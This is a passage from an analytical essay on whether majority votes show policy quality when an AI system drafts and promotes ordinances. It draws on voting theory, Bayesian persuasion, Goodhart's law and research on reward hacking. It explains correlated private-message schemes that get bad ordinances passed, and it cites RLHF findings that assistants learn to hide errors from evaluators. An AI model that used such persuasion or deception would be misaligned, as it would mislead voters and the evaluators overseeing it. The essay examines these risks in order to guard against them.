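
Estlund's test of reliability is harder to apply when a single AI drafts the proposals. Suppose five in six of its drafts are good and residents approve all of them. The city gets good ordinances 83% of the time, far more often than a coin toss would choose them, but the votes contribute nothing and a win has a likelihood ratio of 1. The process as a whole, including drafting, may pass the test, but its reliability comes from the AI, and a reasonable resident might refuse to accept the system as an expert. Estlund makes a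 similar argument against rule by experts: even if some people know better, reasonable citizens can disagree about who they are.

### Voters who err in the same direction

According to one popular argument, majorities can be trusted even though most voters know little. If 90% of voters guess at random and 10% know the answer, the guesses split evenly and the better option gets 55% of the vote. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that uninformed voters do not guess at random. If 56% of the uninformed voters in this example choose the worse option, the better option gets just under half the vote and loses.

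Caplan's main evidence is a 1996 survey that asked the public and professional economists the same questions about the American economy. Compared with economists, the public underrated markets and foreign trade, worried too much about technology destroying jobs, and was too gloomy about the economy. Caplan's explanation is that one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter can hold on to a comforting but mistaken belief about tariffs with practically no personal consequences.

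Caplan judges voters by whether they agree with economists, who could be biased too. To check for this, he adjusted statistically for differences in income, job security and ideology, and found that most of the gap between economists and the public remained. I think a better objection is that agreeing with experts about general principles is different from predicting what a particular policy will do. Grim and colleagues cite decades of research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found few signs that political expertise made people better forecasters. Caplan's evidence is also about broad economic beliefs, so an observer would need separate evidence that residents share an error about speed limits.

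Where voters do share a bias, however, a win is stronger evidence for a policy that goes against the bias than for one that fits it. Suppose voters distrust foreign trade, and proposals to raise tariffs win 85% of the time when they are good and 75% when they are bad. A win then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. If proposals to cut tariffs win 30% of the time when good and 10% when bad, a win has a likelihood ratio of 3. (These rates are invented.) An AI system with information about voters' biases can choose proposals to suit them, so an observer should be most careful when it proposes something voters were already inclined to support.

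### Equal votes for the uninformed

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that if voters are often ignorant or biased, giving them all equal power is unfair to the people who must live with the results. He thinks citizens can fairly object to an incompetent electorate, just as a defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence. He proposes experimenting with epistocracy, which gives more political power to people who know more, for instance through extra votes for those who pass a test of basic political knowledge.

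In a 2021 debate with Brennan, quoted by Romaniega, Landemore replies that deliberation filters out bad reasoning, so one more uninformed voice will at most delay the conclusion. She adds that a government of the knowledgeable will eventually face a problem for which it needs the people it excluded. Romaniega answers that Landemore assumes this filtering instead of showing it, and that less able members can leave a group stuck on a poor solution. He suggests testing a milder system in which everyone keeps at least one vote and better-informed voters get more. Kogelmann (2026), in *Sortition and cognitive ability*, takes up a related objection to legislatures chosen by lot, that they would make government worse because ordinary citizens have lower cognitive ability than elected officials.

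Estlund may have the strongest reply to Brennan. People who do well on a knowledge test may share biases that come with their education, income or race, and these could do more harm than their knowledge does good. Nobody can correct for the biases that haven't been identified. Brennan could answer that the present electorate has biases too, so comparing the two groups requires evidence that neither he nor Estlund has in full.

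Giving informed residents more votes would not help the observer much if those residents got their information from the AI. A test that asked how many injuries the limit would prevent might just pick out the people who had read and believed the leaflet. The same problem would arise if citizens in Kogelmann's legislature made up for lower ability by consulting the system that drafted the bill.

Brennan also discusses a method that an observer could use without taking away anyone's vote. Pollsters test people's factual knowledge, ask about their policy preferences and background, and then estimate how the same public would vote if everyone knew the facts. In the speed-limit case, the questions could cover stopping distances and the city's past injury figures, taken from sources the AI did not write. If support were much lower among residents who knew those facts than among similar residents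 who did not, the 58% would be weaker evidence that the ordinance is good.

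## Theory: a proposer who chooses what voters learn

The earlier examples used invented win rates and assumed the persuader's skill. Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics, derives such rates from the voters' own reasoning. In this theory the proposer never lies, and its only power is to choose what voters will find out. Voters know that it wants a yes, and they update their beliefs by the same odds rule that an observer would use.

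### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains the theory with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report everything he finds.

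If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the result is incriminating, the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

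No other investigation would get the prosecutor more convictions. If incriminating results left the judge more than 50% sure of guilt, he could loosen the tests slightly so that they incriminated a few more innocent people, and she would still convict. He also has no reason to let any guilty defendant go, so everyone she acquits is innocent.

For an observer who shares the judge's starting belief, a conviction therefore raises the probability of guilt only from 30% to 50%, a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (3/7), or about 2.3. An acquittal proves that the defendant is innocent.

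The AI system that drafted the speed limit could do something similar by choosing a pilot study. Suppose residents think the ordinance has a 30% chance of being good and will vote yes if that chance rises to at least 50%. A study that measured injuries over several years might show whether the ordinance is good. A three-month study of average speeds might give favorable results for every good ordinance and for three in seven bad ones. If the system runs the speed study and publishes every figure, the ordinance passes 60% of the time, compared with 30% under the injury study. If residents had started above 50%, the system would do best to run no study. Every ordinance would then pass, and a win would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

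As with the better drafter and the better persuader, you can't tell from a record of wins how many of the cases were good. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, imagines a newcomer who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If a zealous prosecutor designed every investigation to win, half of those convicted and none of those acquitted were guilty, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. If every investigation uncovered the truth, 40% were guilty.

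However clever the prosecutor is, a conviction always means that guilt is at least as likely as innocence, because the judge would otherwise acquit. A majority of voters has no such protection, even if each voter reasons as well as the judge does.

### A proposal that always passes and always should fail

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the clearest demonstration. Three voters, A, B and C, decide by simple majority whether to adopt a proposal. There are three equally likely states of the world, and in each state one voter gains from the proposal and the other two lose. If the proposal fails, everyone's payoff is zero.

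| | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Voter B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| Voter C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

The voters could be three districts in a city. A new speed limit will divert passing traffic from one district into the other two, and nobody knows yet which district will benefit.

With no further information, each voter expects to lose 0.3, since (1.1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 3 = −0.3, so all three vote no. With full information, the two losers vote no and the proposal fails two to one.

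The proposer can instead commission a study that rules out one of the two false states. If the true state is a, the study reports "not b" or "not c" with equal probability, and it works the same way for the other states. If it reports "not c", states a and b are equally likely, so A and B each expect a gain of (1.1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.05 and vote yes. C is certain to lose 1 and votes no. If the study reports "not b", A and C form the majority, and if it reports "not a", B and C do.

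The proposal passes every time. Before the study, each voter has a two-thirds chance of joining the majority and expecting a gain of 0.05, and a one-third chance of a certain loss of 1. Each voter's expected loss is therefore 0.3, so all three would be better off without the study. Nobody has lied to the voters, and each votes correctly given what they know.

A win has a likelihood ratio of 1 here, because the proposal wins in all three states. Knowing who voted yes gives some information, since a majority of A and B rules out state c. But the group loses 0.9 in total in every state, so the proposal is always bad by a standard that adds up gains and losses. An observer who checked the study would find nothing false in it. The problem is the question the proposer chose, and to notice it the observer would have to ask which other studies the proposer could have commissioned.

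The example depends on voters having conflicting interests, but Alonso and Câmara show that the same problem can arise without such conflict. Under simple majority rule, the proposer's study leaves a majority of voters no better off, and may leave them worse off even if all voters would agree once they knew the facts. These voters can still differ in how much proof they want, so a proposer can design a study whose different results win over different majorities.

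Requiring more than a simple majority can help. If the three voters had to be unanimous, no study could get the proposal through, because each voter would need to think their own state at least 48% likely, and three such probabilities add up to more than one. In general, under unanimity the proposer's study never leaves any voter worse off. Supermajority rules can also help when voters rank the states in the same order, for instance because they all prefer a higher-quality proposal. If a majority of these voters would reject the proposal without more information, a majority likes any supermajority rule at least as well as simple majority. If they would also all agree once they knew the facts, raising the required number of votes, up to unanimity, never leaves any voter worse off.

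This is because an audience that is harder to persuade gets better evidence. If the judge convicted only when at least 75% sure of guilt, the prosecutor would have to use an investigation that incriminated only one in seven innocent defendants. He would win 40% of his cases instead of 60%, and a conviction would have a likelihood ratio of 7. List's formula, described earlier, gave no reason to require a fixed proportion such as two thirds, but it took the voters' evidence as given. When the proposer chooses that evidence, the choice depends on the voting rule.

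Voters might prefer to keep simple majority and promise to reject any proposal without a fully informative study. Alonso and Câmara doubt that voters could keep that promise. Once a good but imperfect study favours the proposal, a majority wants to approve it, and the minority would struggle to prove that the study was not informative enough. Asking someone else to endorse the proposal may not help either, because a proposer who can choose the endorser can do as well as with the best study by picking someone less biased towards the proposal than the proposer but more biased than the voters.

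### Voters who ask when their vote would matter

Voters in Alonso and Câmara's model know only what the study reports. Real residents also have knowledge of their own, and a large vote might combine it well enough to defeat a persuader. In the standard model of how this could work, voters are strategic. A strategic voter knows that her vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied, so she votes based on what would probably be true if there were a tie.

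Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) show in *The Swing Voter's Curse* that poorly informed voters with no fixed preference may abstain even when voting takes no money or effort, because if better-informed people are also voting, an uninformed vote is most likely to change the result by overruling them.

Strategic voting can also make large elections very accurate. *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1997) studies voters who have different preferences and each hold a little private information. In a large election, the winner is almost certain to be the one who would have won if every voter had known what all the others knew. This modern result is related to Condorcet's theorem, and it holds even though some voters always back the same side, because the others adjust their votes to compensate. It generally fails if nobody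 knows how preferences are distributed, for example how many residents would oppose any new speed limit.

In *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, Heese and Lauermann (2025) add a persuader to this model. They prove that the persuader can bring about any result in some equilibrium of a large election, just by giving voters additional information. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by changing only their own actions. For example, the persuader could get every policy passed, or only the bad ones.

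In the speed-limit case, a system that wanted every ordinance to pass would send each resident one of three private messages: "good", "bad" or "unclear". Residents know the rules by which it chooses:

- If the ordinance is good, almost always everyone receives "good". On rare occasions nearly everyone receives "unclear", and a stray resident may receive "bad".
- If the ordinance is bad, almost always everyone receives "bad". On rare occasions everyone receives "unclear".

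Suppose a resident receives "bad". On its own, the message means the ordinance is almost certainly bad. But she considers only the case where the other votes are tied. In this equilibrium, most people who receive "bad" vote yes, so if everyone has received it, the ordinance wins by a landslide and a tie is nearly impossible. If nearly everyone has received "unclear", people rely on their own knowledge and the vote is closer. A tie would therefore suggest that the others received "unclear" and that she received a stray "bad", which the system sends only when the ordinance is good. So she votes yes. Everyone else reasons the same way, and a bad ordinance passes by a landslide.

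Heese and Lauermann also show that a public message, such as a leaflet that every resident reads, would not change the result of a large election. It only changes the belief that everyone starts from. Residents still combine that belief with their private knowledge, and the election still reaches the result it would reach with full information. Private messages that are independent of one another don't change the result either, since they just give residents more information of the kind they already had. To change the result, the sender has to communicate privately and make the messages depend on one another.

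The sender does not need to know much about the voters, because the same scheme works for any prior beliefs, private information and mixture of preferences within the model's broad limits. It also works under supermajority rules, which helped against Alonso and Câmara's proposer, unless too many voters always back the same side. The sender hardly needs to be bound by its announced rules, and its knowledge of the facts can be imperfect if it is good enough compared with the voters'. Small groups are vulnerable too. In one numerical example, a sender gets a group of 11 voters to choose its preferred policy 93% of the time.

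Heese and Lauermann conclude that an outside observer who knows voters have some good information, but can't rule out that they received more from another source, can't rule out any result. Such an observer can't work out the likelihood ratio of a win from the theory alone.

### One system, many private conversations

Heese and Lauermann discuss social media and dubious posts, not chatbots, so applying their theorem to an AI system is an inference. The theorem requires messages that are private and that can depend on one another. A chatbot that answers thousands of residents separately meets both conditions, because no resident sees what the others were told and a single system produces all the answers. A leaflet is public, while twenty canvassers who each argue the case in their own way speak privately but perhaps fairly independently, and could not easily coordinate as closely as a single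 system can. If the theorem does apply to chatbots, publishing the conversations before the vote would be a useful safeguard, because in the model, making all the messages public would almost always reveal the truth.

This shows what a chatbot's position makes possible, but it is much weaker evidence that any chatbot would exploit that position or that residents would respond as the model predicts. One reason to doubt the prediction about residents is that it requires them to vote on the basis of extremely unlikely events. In the version that Heese and Lauermann use for their proof, with 20,001 voters, any particular resident has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of receiving a stray "bad" message when the ordinance is good. She has to base her vote on that possibility because a tie in the landslide case is even less likely. She therefore votes for the ordinance even though she correctly believes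 it is almost certainly bad. A survey that asked residents whether they thought the ordinance was good would expose the manipulation.

Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022), in *Social Media and Democracy*, reject the assumption of strategic voting because people in ordinary elections know that their chance of deciding the result is practically zero. In their model, everyone votes sincerely, for whichever option seems more likely to be better. Heese and Lauermann point to evidence of strategic voting among shareholders and in laboratory juries, and calculate that their scheme still works almost every time with 199 voters when 40% of them vote sincerely. The share of sincere voters is probably much larger in a city-wide vote.

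Sincere voters, however, are easier to manipulate, because the messages no longer have to depend on one another. In Gradwohl and colleagues' main example, each voter's own information is right 55% of the time, and a social media platform wants option A to win. Both of the following schemes succeed, even though voters know the rules and apply them correctly. In the table, option A is passing an ordinance that the platform wants.

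| Scheme | Voters who receive "good" if it is good | Voters who receive "good" if it is bad | Yes vote if it is good | Yes vote if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the ordinance | 100% | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Leans against the ordinance | 53% | 43% | 79% | 69% |

Everyone else receives "bad". In the first scheme, a voter whose own information was against the ordinance but who receives "good" thinks it 54% likely to be good, which is just enough for her to vote yes. In the second, a voter votes no only if her own information and the platform's message are both against the ordinance, and too few voters are in that position to defeat it even when it is bad. The ordinance always passes under either scheme, so a win has a likelihood ratio of 1.

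The second scheme would be hard to detect. It sends "bad" slightly more often than "good", so an auditor who counted how often a chatbot favoured its own ordinance would find a slight bias against it. The auditor would learn more by comparing what the chatbot tells people about good ordinances with what it tells them about bad ones.

No scheme of this kind can guarantee the platform the result it wants once each voter's own information is right more than about 71% of the time. Residents may well be that accurate about whether their own street feels dangerous, but they are less likely to be so about a forecast of injuries across the city.

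Heese and Lauermann point out another gap in their theorem. The sender's messages that let bad policies win also allow a second equilibrium, in which voters reach the right result. The theorem therefore shows only what a persuader could achieve. They give some reasons to take the bad equilibrium seriously. Voters who receive "good" or "bad" behave more simply in it, and they would behave in much the same way if they expected everyone else to vote sincerely. But these reasons are far from enough to predict how residents would vote.

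### Rival persuaders

All these models have a single sender, but in a real campaign someone usually argues for the other side. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, show how much difference that can make. They add a defence attorney to the courtroom example who wants an acquittal whatever the truth. Acting alone, the defence attorney would investigate nothing, since the judge acquits by default. With both attorneys, the only equilibrium is one in which the judge learns the truth and convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty.

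This happens because either side can add information that the other cannot remove. Suppose the prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge 50% sure of guilt, which is enough to convict. The defence gains by investigating further, because half of these defendants are innocent and the judge would acquit them. If the judge is only 30% sure and ready to acquit, the prosecutor gains by investigating further. Whenever the judge is uncertain, one side wants her to know more. The theory has some experimental support. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* found that two competing senders in a laboratory revealed more in total than one did.

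If this carried over to the ballot, a win against a well-equipped opponent would be strong evidence that the ordinance is good. An opponent could also defeat Heese and Lauermann's persuader by proving publicly that an ordinance was bad, because the private messages could then no longer sway voters.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's result requires that each side be able to carry out any investigation at no cost, including one that builds on whatever the other side has studied. A residents' group that cannot see the AI system's traffic data cannot do this. The people deciding must also see everything both sides produce and absorb it without effort, so that neither side can bury the other's findings under useless material. This assumption is less safe here than in a courtroom because an AI system can write a thousand pages overnight.

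Other work relaxes some of these requirements. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the person deciding hears only one sender but can choose which. She still gets the full benefit of the information because the senders compete to be chosen, as long as they are at least slightly unsure of one another's preferences. A resident who consults only one chatbot might therefore still be well served, if several were available and she knew how each selected what to tell her. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) covers rivals who each reveal the quality of their own proposal. They reveal more as their number grows, approaching full disclosure, which strengthens the earlier case for inviting drafts from several authors.

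Rivals may also want to hide the same fact. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the only open question is whether the CIA obtained the confession by torture. Both attorneys would rather keep the answer from terrorist groups. If they care enough about this, neither reveals anything, even though they disagree about the verdict. The same could happen if the campaign against the speed limit used a chatbot from the company that built the proposer's system. The two chatbots would argue for opposite votes, but both might omit that the company's earlier injury forecasts had been wrong.

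## Theory: what a system learns when votes are its goal

The persuaders in these models know what they want and plan how to get it. A system trained to win votes doesn't need a plan, because training keeps whatever wins approval. That can include a misleading leaflet, even if nobody set out to mislead.

### The most popular of 1,000 drafts

To see what the filter keeps, suppose that approval has two parts:

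approval = policy quality + persuasive effect

The city's system writes 1,000 packages, each an ordinance with its own leaflet. A large panel of residents rates them all, and the city puts the one with the highest approval on the ballot. Quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Persuasive effect is independent of quality and also follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.

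The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If quality has a spread of 1 and persuasion has a spread of 0.5, approval has a spread of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, and the winner's expected approval is 3.24 × 1.12, or about 3.6. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that quality and persuasion contribute to this total in proportion to their variances (the squares of their spreads). Quality's share is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, so the winner's expected quality is about 2.9.

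If persuasion has a spread of 2, the winner's expected approval is about 7.2. Quality's share falls to 1 ÷ 5, so the winner's expected quality is about 1.4. Compared with the first winner, this one has about twice the expected approval and half the expected quality.

On average, both winners are better than a random draft, whose expected quality is 0. A win is therefore still evidence of quality, but in the second case it is weak evidence that the policy is excellent. The first winner has about a 95% chance of being among the best 2.3% of possible ordinances, and the second has about a 27% chance. Writing more packages improves the winner only slowly. If the second system wrote a million, its winner's expected quality would be about 2.2, still below what the first system gets from 1,000.

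Only differences between leaflets affect which package is chosen. If every leaflet added the same 3 points of approval, the choice would be the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that a constant error in a score leaves the ranking unchanged. On the ballot, though, the chosen ordinance competes with the present speed limit, not the other drafts, so a constant boost raises the false approval rate.

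### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which a measure can stop tracking a goal once people optimise it. The 1,000 packages illustrate regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone, and calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount the measure. By that rule, an observer of the second system should count only a fifth of its approval as quality. But to work out that fraction, the observer has to know how much the leaflets vary in persuasiveness, which the vote count doesn't show.

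In extremal Goodhart, selecting for a measure leads to extreme cases where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of a chatbot's answer length. Longer answers may be better within the range that people have rated, but a system that keeps lengthening them will eventually pass the point where length helps.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing whatever made it informative. Suppose careful officials used to consult the ambulance service and also write clear leaflets, so a clear leaflet was a sign of a well-drafted ordinance. If an AI system writes a clear leaflet for every ordinance, clarity is no longer a sign of good drafting. Win rates from past human campaigns may then mislead an observer, even if residents judge as they did before.

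The adversarial variant involves someone with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Rewarding a system for votes similarly gives it an incentive to raise approval in ways the developer hadn't considered, such as releasing the pilot study's results only in weeks when they look good. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

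### When a win tells the observer nothing

When quality and persuasion are independent and normally distributed, more approval always means higher expected quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on how common extreme values of persuasion are. A distribution has heavy tails if very large values, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve. If persuasion is independent of quality and has light enough tails, expected quality rises without limit as the required approval rises, provided quality has no upper limit. If persuasion instead has heavy tails and quality does not, expected quality falls back to the average of all drafts as the required approval rises, and the likelihood ratio of a win approaches 1.

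For example, suppose the chance that a leaflet's persuasive effect exceeds x is 1/x², for any x above 1, and quality has a spread of 1 as before. The most approved package then has an expected quality of about 0.7 if it is chosen from ten, about 0.08 if from 1,000, and below 0.01 if from a million. Among ten leaflets, most have similar effects, so the ordinance often decides which package wins. Among a million, a few are so persuasive that one of them wins whatever ordinance it comes with.

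Developers often penalise a system for moving far from its original behaviour, to try to limit such errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors have heavy tails, because a system can get a huge average reward from very rare, extreme outputs. Vote shares can't exceed 100%, which rules out this particular failure. But a cap doesn't change which of 1,000 packages comes first, unless it creates a tie.

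Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, the preference predictors that RLHF relies on, and found mostly light tails. This is mildly reassuring about chatbot training but is little evidence about leaflets. Most leaflets might move support by a point or two, while one falsely claiming that insurers will raise premiums if the ordinance fails might move it by ten.

### When a win counts against the policy

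Persuasion may also come at the expense of quality. If the ordinance exempts the four widest roads, the leaflet can promise that nobody's commute will get longer, but those may be the roads where most injuries happen. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, give quality's share of approval when the two parts follow normal distributions and are correlated:

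share = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of persuasion, and c is their covariance, which is negative when the more persuasive packages tend to be worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for cases where quality varies more than persuasion, and the share is then always positive. When persuasion varies more, the same arithmetic can give a negative share, which happens once c falls below −a. For the winner among 1,000 packages it gives these figures:

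| Spread of persuasion | Correlation with quality | Winner's expected approval | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 8.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 4.6 | −1.1 |

In the bottom row, the most popular package is worse than one picked at random. A win there has a likelihood ratio below 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form with heavy-tailed errors, in which the largest errors go with the lowest quality and selection drives quality to its minimum. Light-tailed errors do not always protect quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, errors affect only middling options, and selecting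 for ever higher scores then picks those options over excellent ones. This could happen with ordinances if residents recognised very good and very bad ones unaided but relied on the leaflet to judge the rest.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a system's score on its training measure keeps rising while its true performance falls. The best-known early measurement is by Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model in place of people because human judgments were expensive. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, then optimised new answers against the smaller models and checked how the large one scored them.

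One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, as the city does with its packages. The large model's score then followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the system from its starting behaviour, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The score rises at first, peaks when d reaches α/(2β), and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. Regressional Goodhart alone can't make the true score fall, so they attribute the fall mainly to the extremal kind. Kwa and colleagues, having found light tails, suspect that errors and quality depend on each other.

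The experiment covers only part of the city's problem. The large model stood in for people's judgments, so the experiment shows how predicted approval diverges from actual approval. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment left out a further gap, between people's judgments and what they really want. In the speed-limit case, that is the gap between approval and policy quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that this kind of gap can also widen when human evaluators work under time limits.

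Later work found over-optimisation in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that learn from people's choices without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a medical model's score on an independent test peaked at 31.2% and then declined while its training score climbed to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model became less accurate as its answers came to look more lawyerly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes other possible patterns, including steady improvement and an early decline followed by recovery, so the fall is not inevitable.

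*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. In its theory, when feedback is the limiting factor, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%. The paper's experiments fitted this pattern closely, and it likens training on feedback to choosing among independent normal draws with a noisy judge. This gives the model of 1,000 packages some support, although the experiments again used a reward model in place of people.

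### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Residents can approve only of what they see or are told. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF rewards when people judge an AI on such partial information. In one example, an AI assistant tries to install software, and a person judges its work by reading a log. If the installation fails, the log shows an error message unless the assistant has added a command to hide errors. When the log shows no message, the person can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation, which they mind less than a failure. Unless the person is suspicious enough that a failure was hidden, the assistant earns more reward by hiding errors than by showing them.

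In general, the system learns to maximise how good its work looks, given what evaluators see and believe. Lang and colleagues prove a theorem for cases where the same events always produce the same observations. If the behaviour that looks best is not the best behaviour, and the best behaviour does not look best, a system trained for looks must show at least one of two faults:

- Deceptive inflation means that evaluators overestimate the system's work more than they would overestimate the best system's work, and it looks better than the best system.
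- Overjustification means that evaluators underestimate its work less, but its real performance is worse than the best system's.

Leaving ambulance delays out of the leaflet would be deceptive inflation. Overjustification is easier to miss because the information people get is accurate. For example, the city might spend its road-safety money on flashing signs that every resident sees, even though rebuilding one dangerous junction would prevent more injuries.

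Suspicion helps only up to a point. In another of the examples, a successful installation normally produces no message. An evaluator who doubts that silence means success trains the assistant to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. Similarly, a panel that distrusts short leaflets might get 80-page ones. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example does better because she knows how the prosecutor chose his tests. Lang and colleagues likewise find that an evaluator who knew exactly how the system behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would reward real performance. A panel rating a system in training lacks that knowledge and often has little time. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) starts from this time limit in the case of AI agents.

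Developers can partly correct for this by giving the learning algorithm information about what evaluators can see. In four small tests where ordinary RLHF never learned the best behaviour, the corrected version learned it in three of them. But the same feedback can fit several accounts of what people want, and then no algorithm can identify the right one without more information.

### When better policy is the easiest way to win

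Training on votes can also produce better ordinances. Suppose an improvement to the ordinance would raise support by 10 points if every resident noticed it, and a change to the leaflet that takes as much training to learn would raise support by 4. If more than 40% of residents would notice the improvement, it earns more reward than the change to the leaflet.

Residents will notice more if they can try the limit before they vote. During a six-month trial, a driver can time her commute and find out within a week whether the limit adds a minute, as the leaflet said. If trials cut the spread of persuasion from 2 to 0.5, the winner's expected quality would rise from 1.4 to 2.9. But six months is too short to show much about injuries, so training on these votes could favour ordinances that keep trips short over safer ones.

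*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to collect ratings after people have seen results. Someone who rates advice immediately is partly rating a prediction of its results, and the advice itself can inflate that prediction. Once the person has seen the outcome, exaggeration no longer raises the rating. This holds even if the outcome is only simulated by the AI's own model of the world, provided the simulation doesn't depend on what the AI told the person. In experiments, mostly with simulated users, systems trained on immediate ratings pleased users while serving them worse, and training on ratings given after a simulated outcome largely corrected this. A city could show its panel two simulated years of traffic before asking for ratings, as long as the leaflet's claims couldn't influence the simulation.

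Several conditions therefore tip training towards better policy or better persuasion:

- **How much the leaflets differ.** If a neutral official writes a plain summary of every draft and residents see nothing else, the system has little to gain from persuasive writing.
- **What residents can check before they vote.** Training favours benefits that they notice over benefits that they don't, and does little to remove hidden costs.
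- **Whether the truth is an advantage.** If opponents can examine the leaflet and answer it, good ordinances are easier to defend, and persuasion goes with quality. In the table, a correlation of +0.5 raises the winner's expected quality from 1.4 to 2.5.
- **Whether the developer collects fresh feedback.** Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model on new judgments should reduce over-optimisation, but not the regressional kind, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each round. New residents may also fall for the same leaflets as the old ones.
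- **How hard the system searches.** Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, flawed goal tends to cause a catastrophe, while one with the right limit on its capability produces valuable results. With heavy-tailed persuasion, even the city would do better to choose from ten packages than from 1,000.

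## Experiments on people: wording, framing and misjudged policies

The models above leave open how much a policy's description affects votes. Psychologists and political scientists were measuring this long before AI, usually by describing the same policy in two ways and giving each description to a random half of a group. If support then differs by more than chance would explain, the description caused the difference.

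### One programme in two descriptions

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between Programs A and B. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Under Program B, there was a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 chose between Programs C and D. Under Program C, "400 people will die". Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

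A and C are the same programme, but 72% of the first group chose A and only 22% of the second group chose C. This is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same options in different words. Tversky and Kahneman attribute it to people's tendency to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

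The effect has held up, though it now looks smaller. Klein and colleagues repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014) and found an effect a little over half the original size. Researchers also disagree about what the effect means. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make A a better programme than C. In his experiment, the effect vanished when the wording was "exactly 200". Chick, Reyna and Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect remained after this kind of clarification.

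The leaflet on the speed limit could give the same forecast by saying that the ordinance will prevent a quarter of injuries or that three quarters will still happen. If residents passed the ordinance under one description and rejected it under the other, the result would depend on whoever wrote the leaflet. The disease problem shows that people choose inconsistently, but it doesn't show which description leads to the better choice, because the expected number of deaths is the same under every programme.

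Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems does show a bad choice. They gave 150 people two decisions at once:

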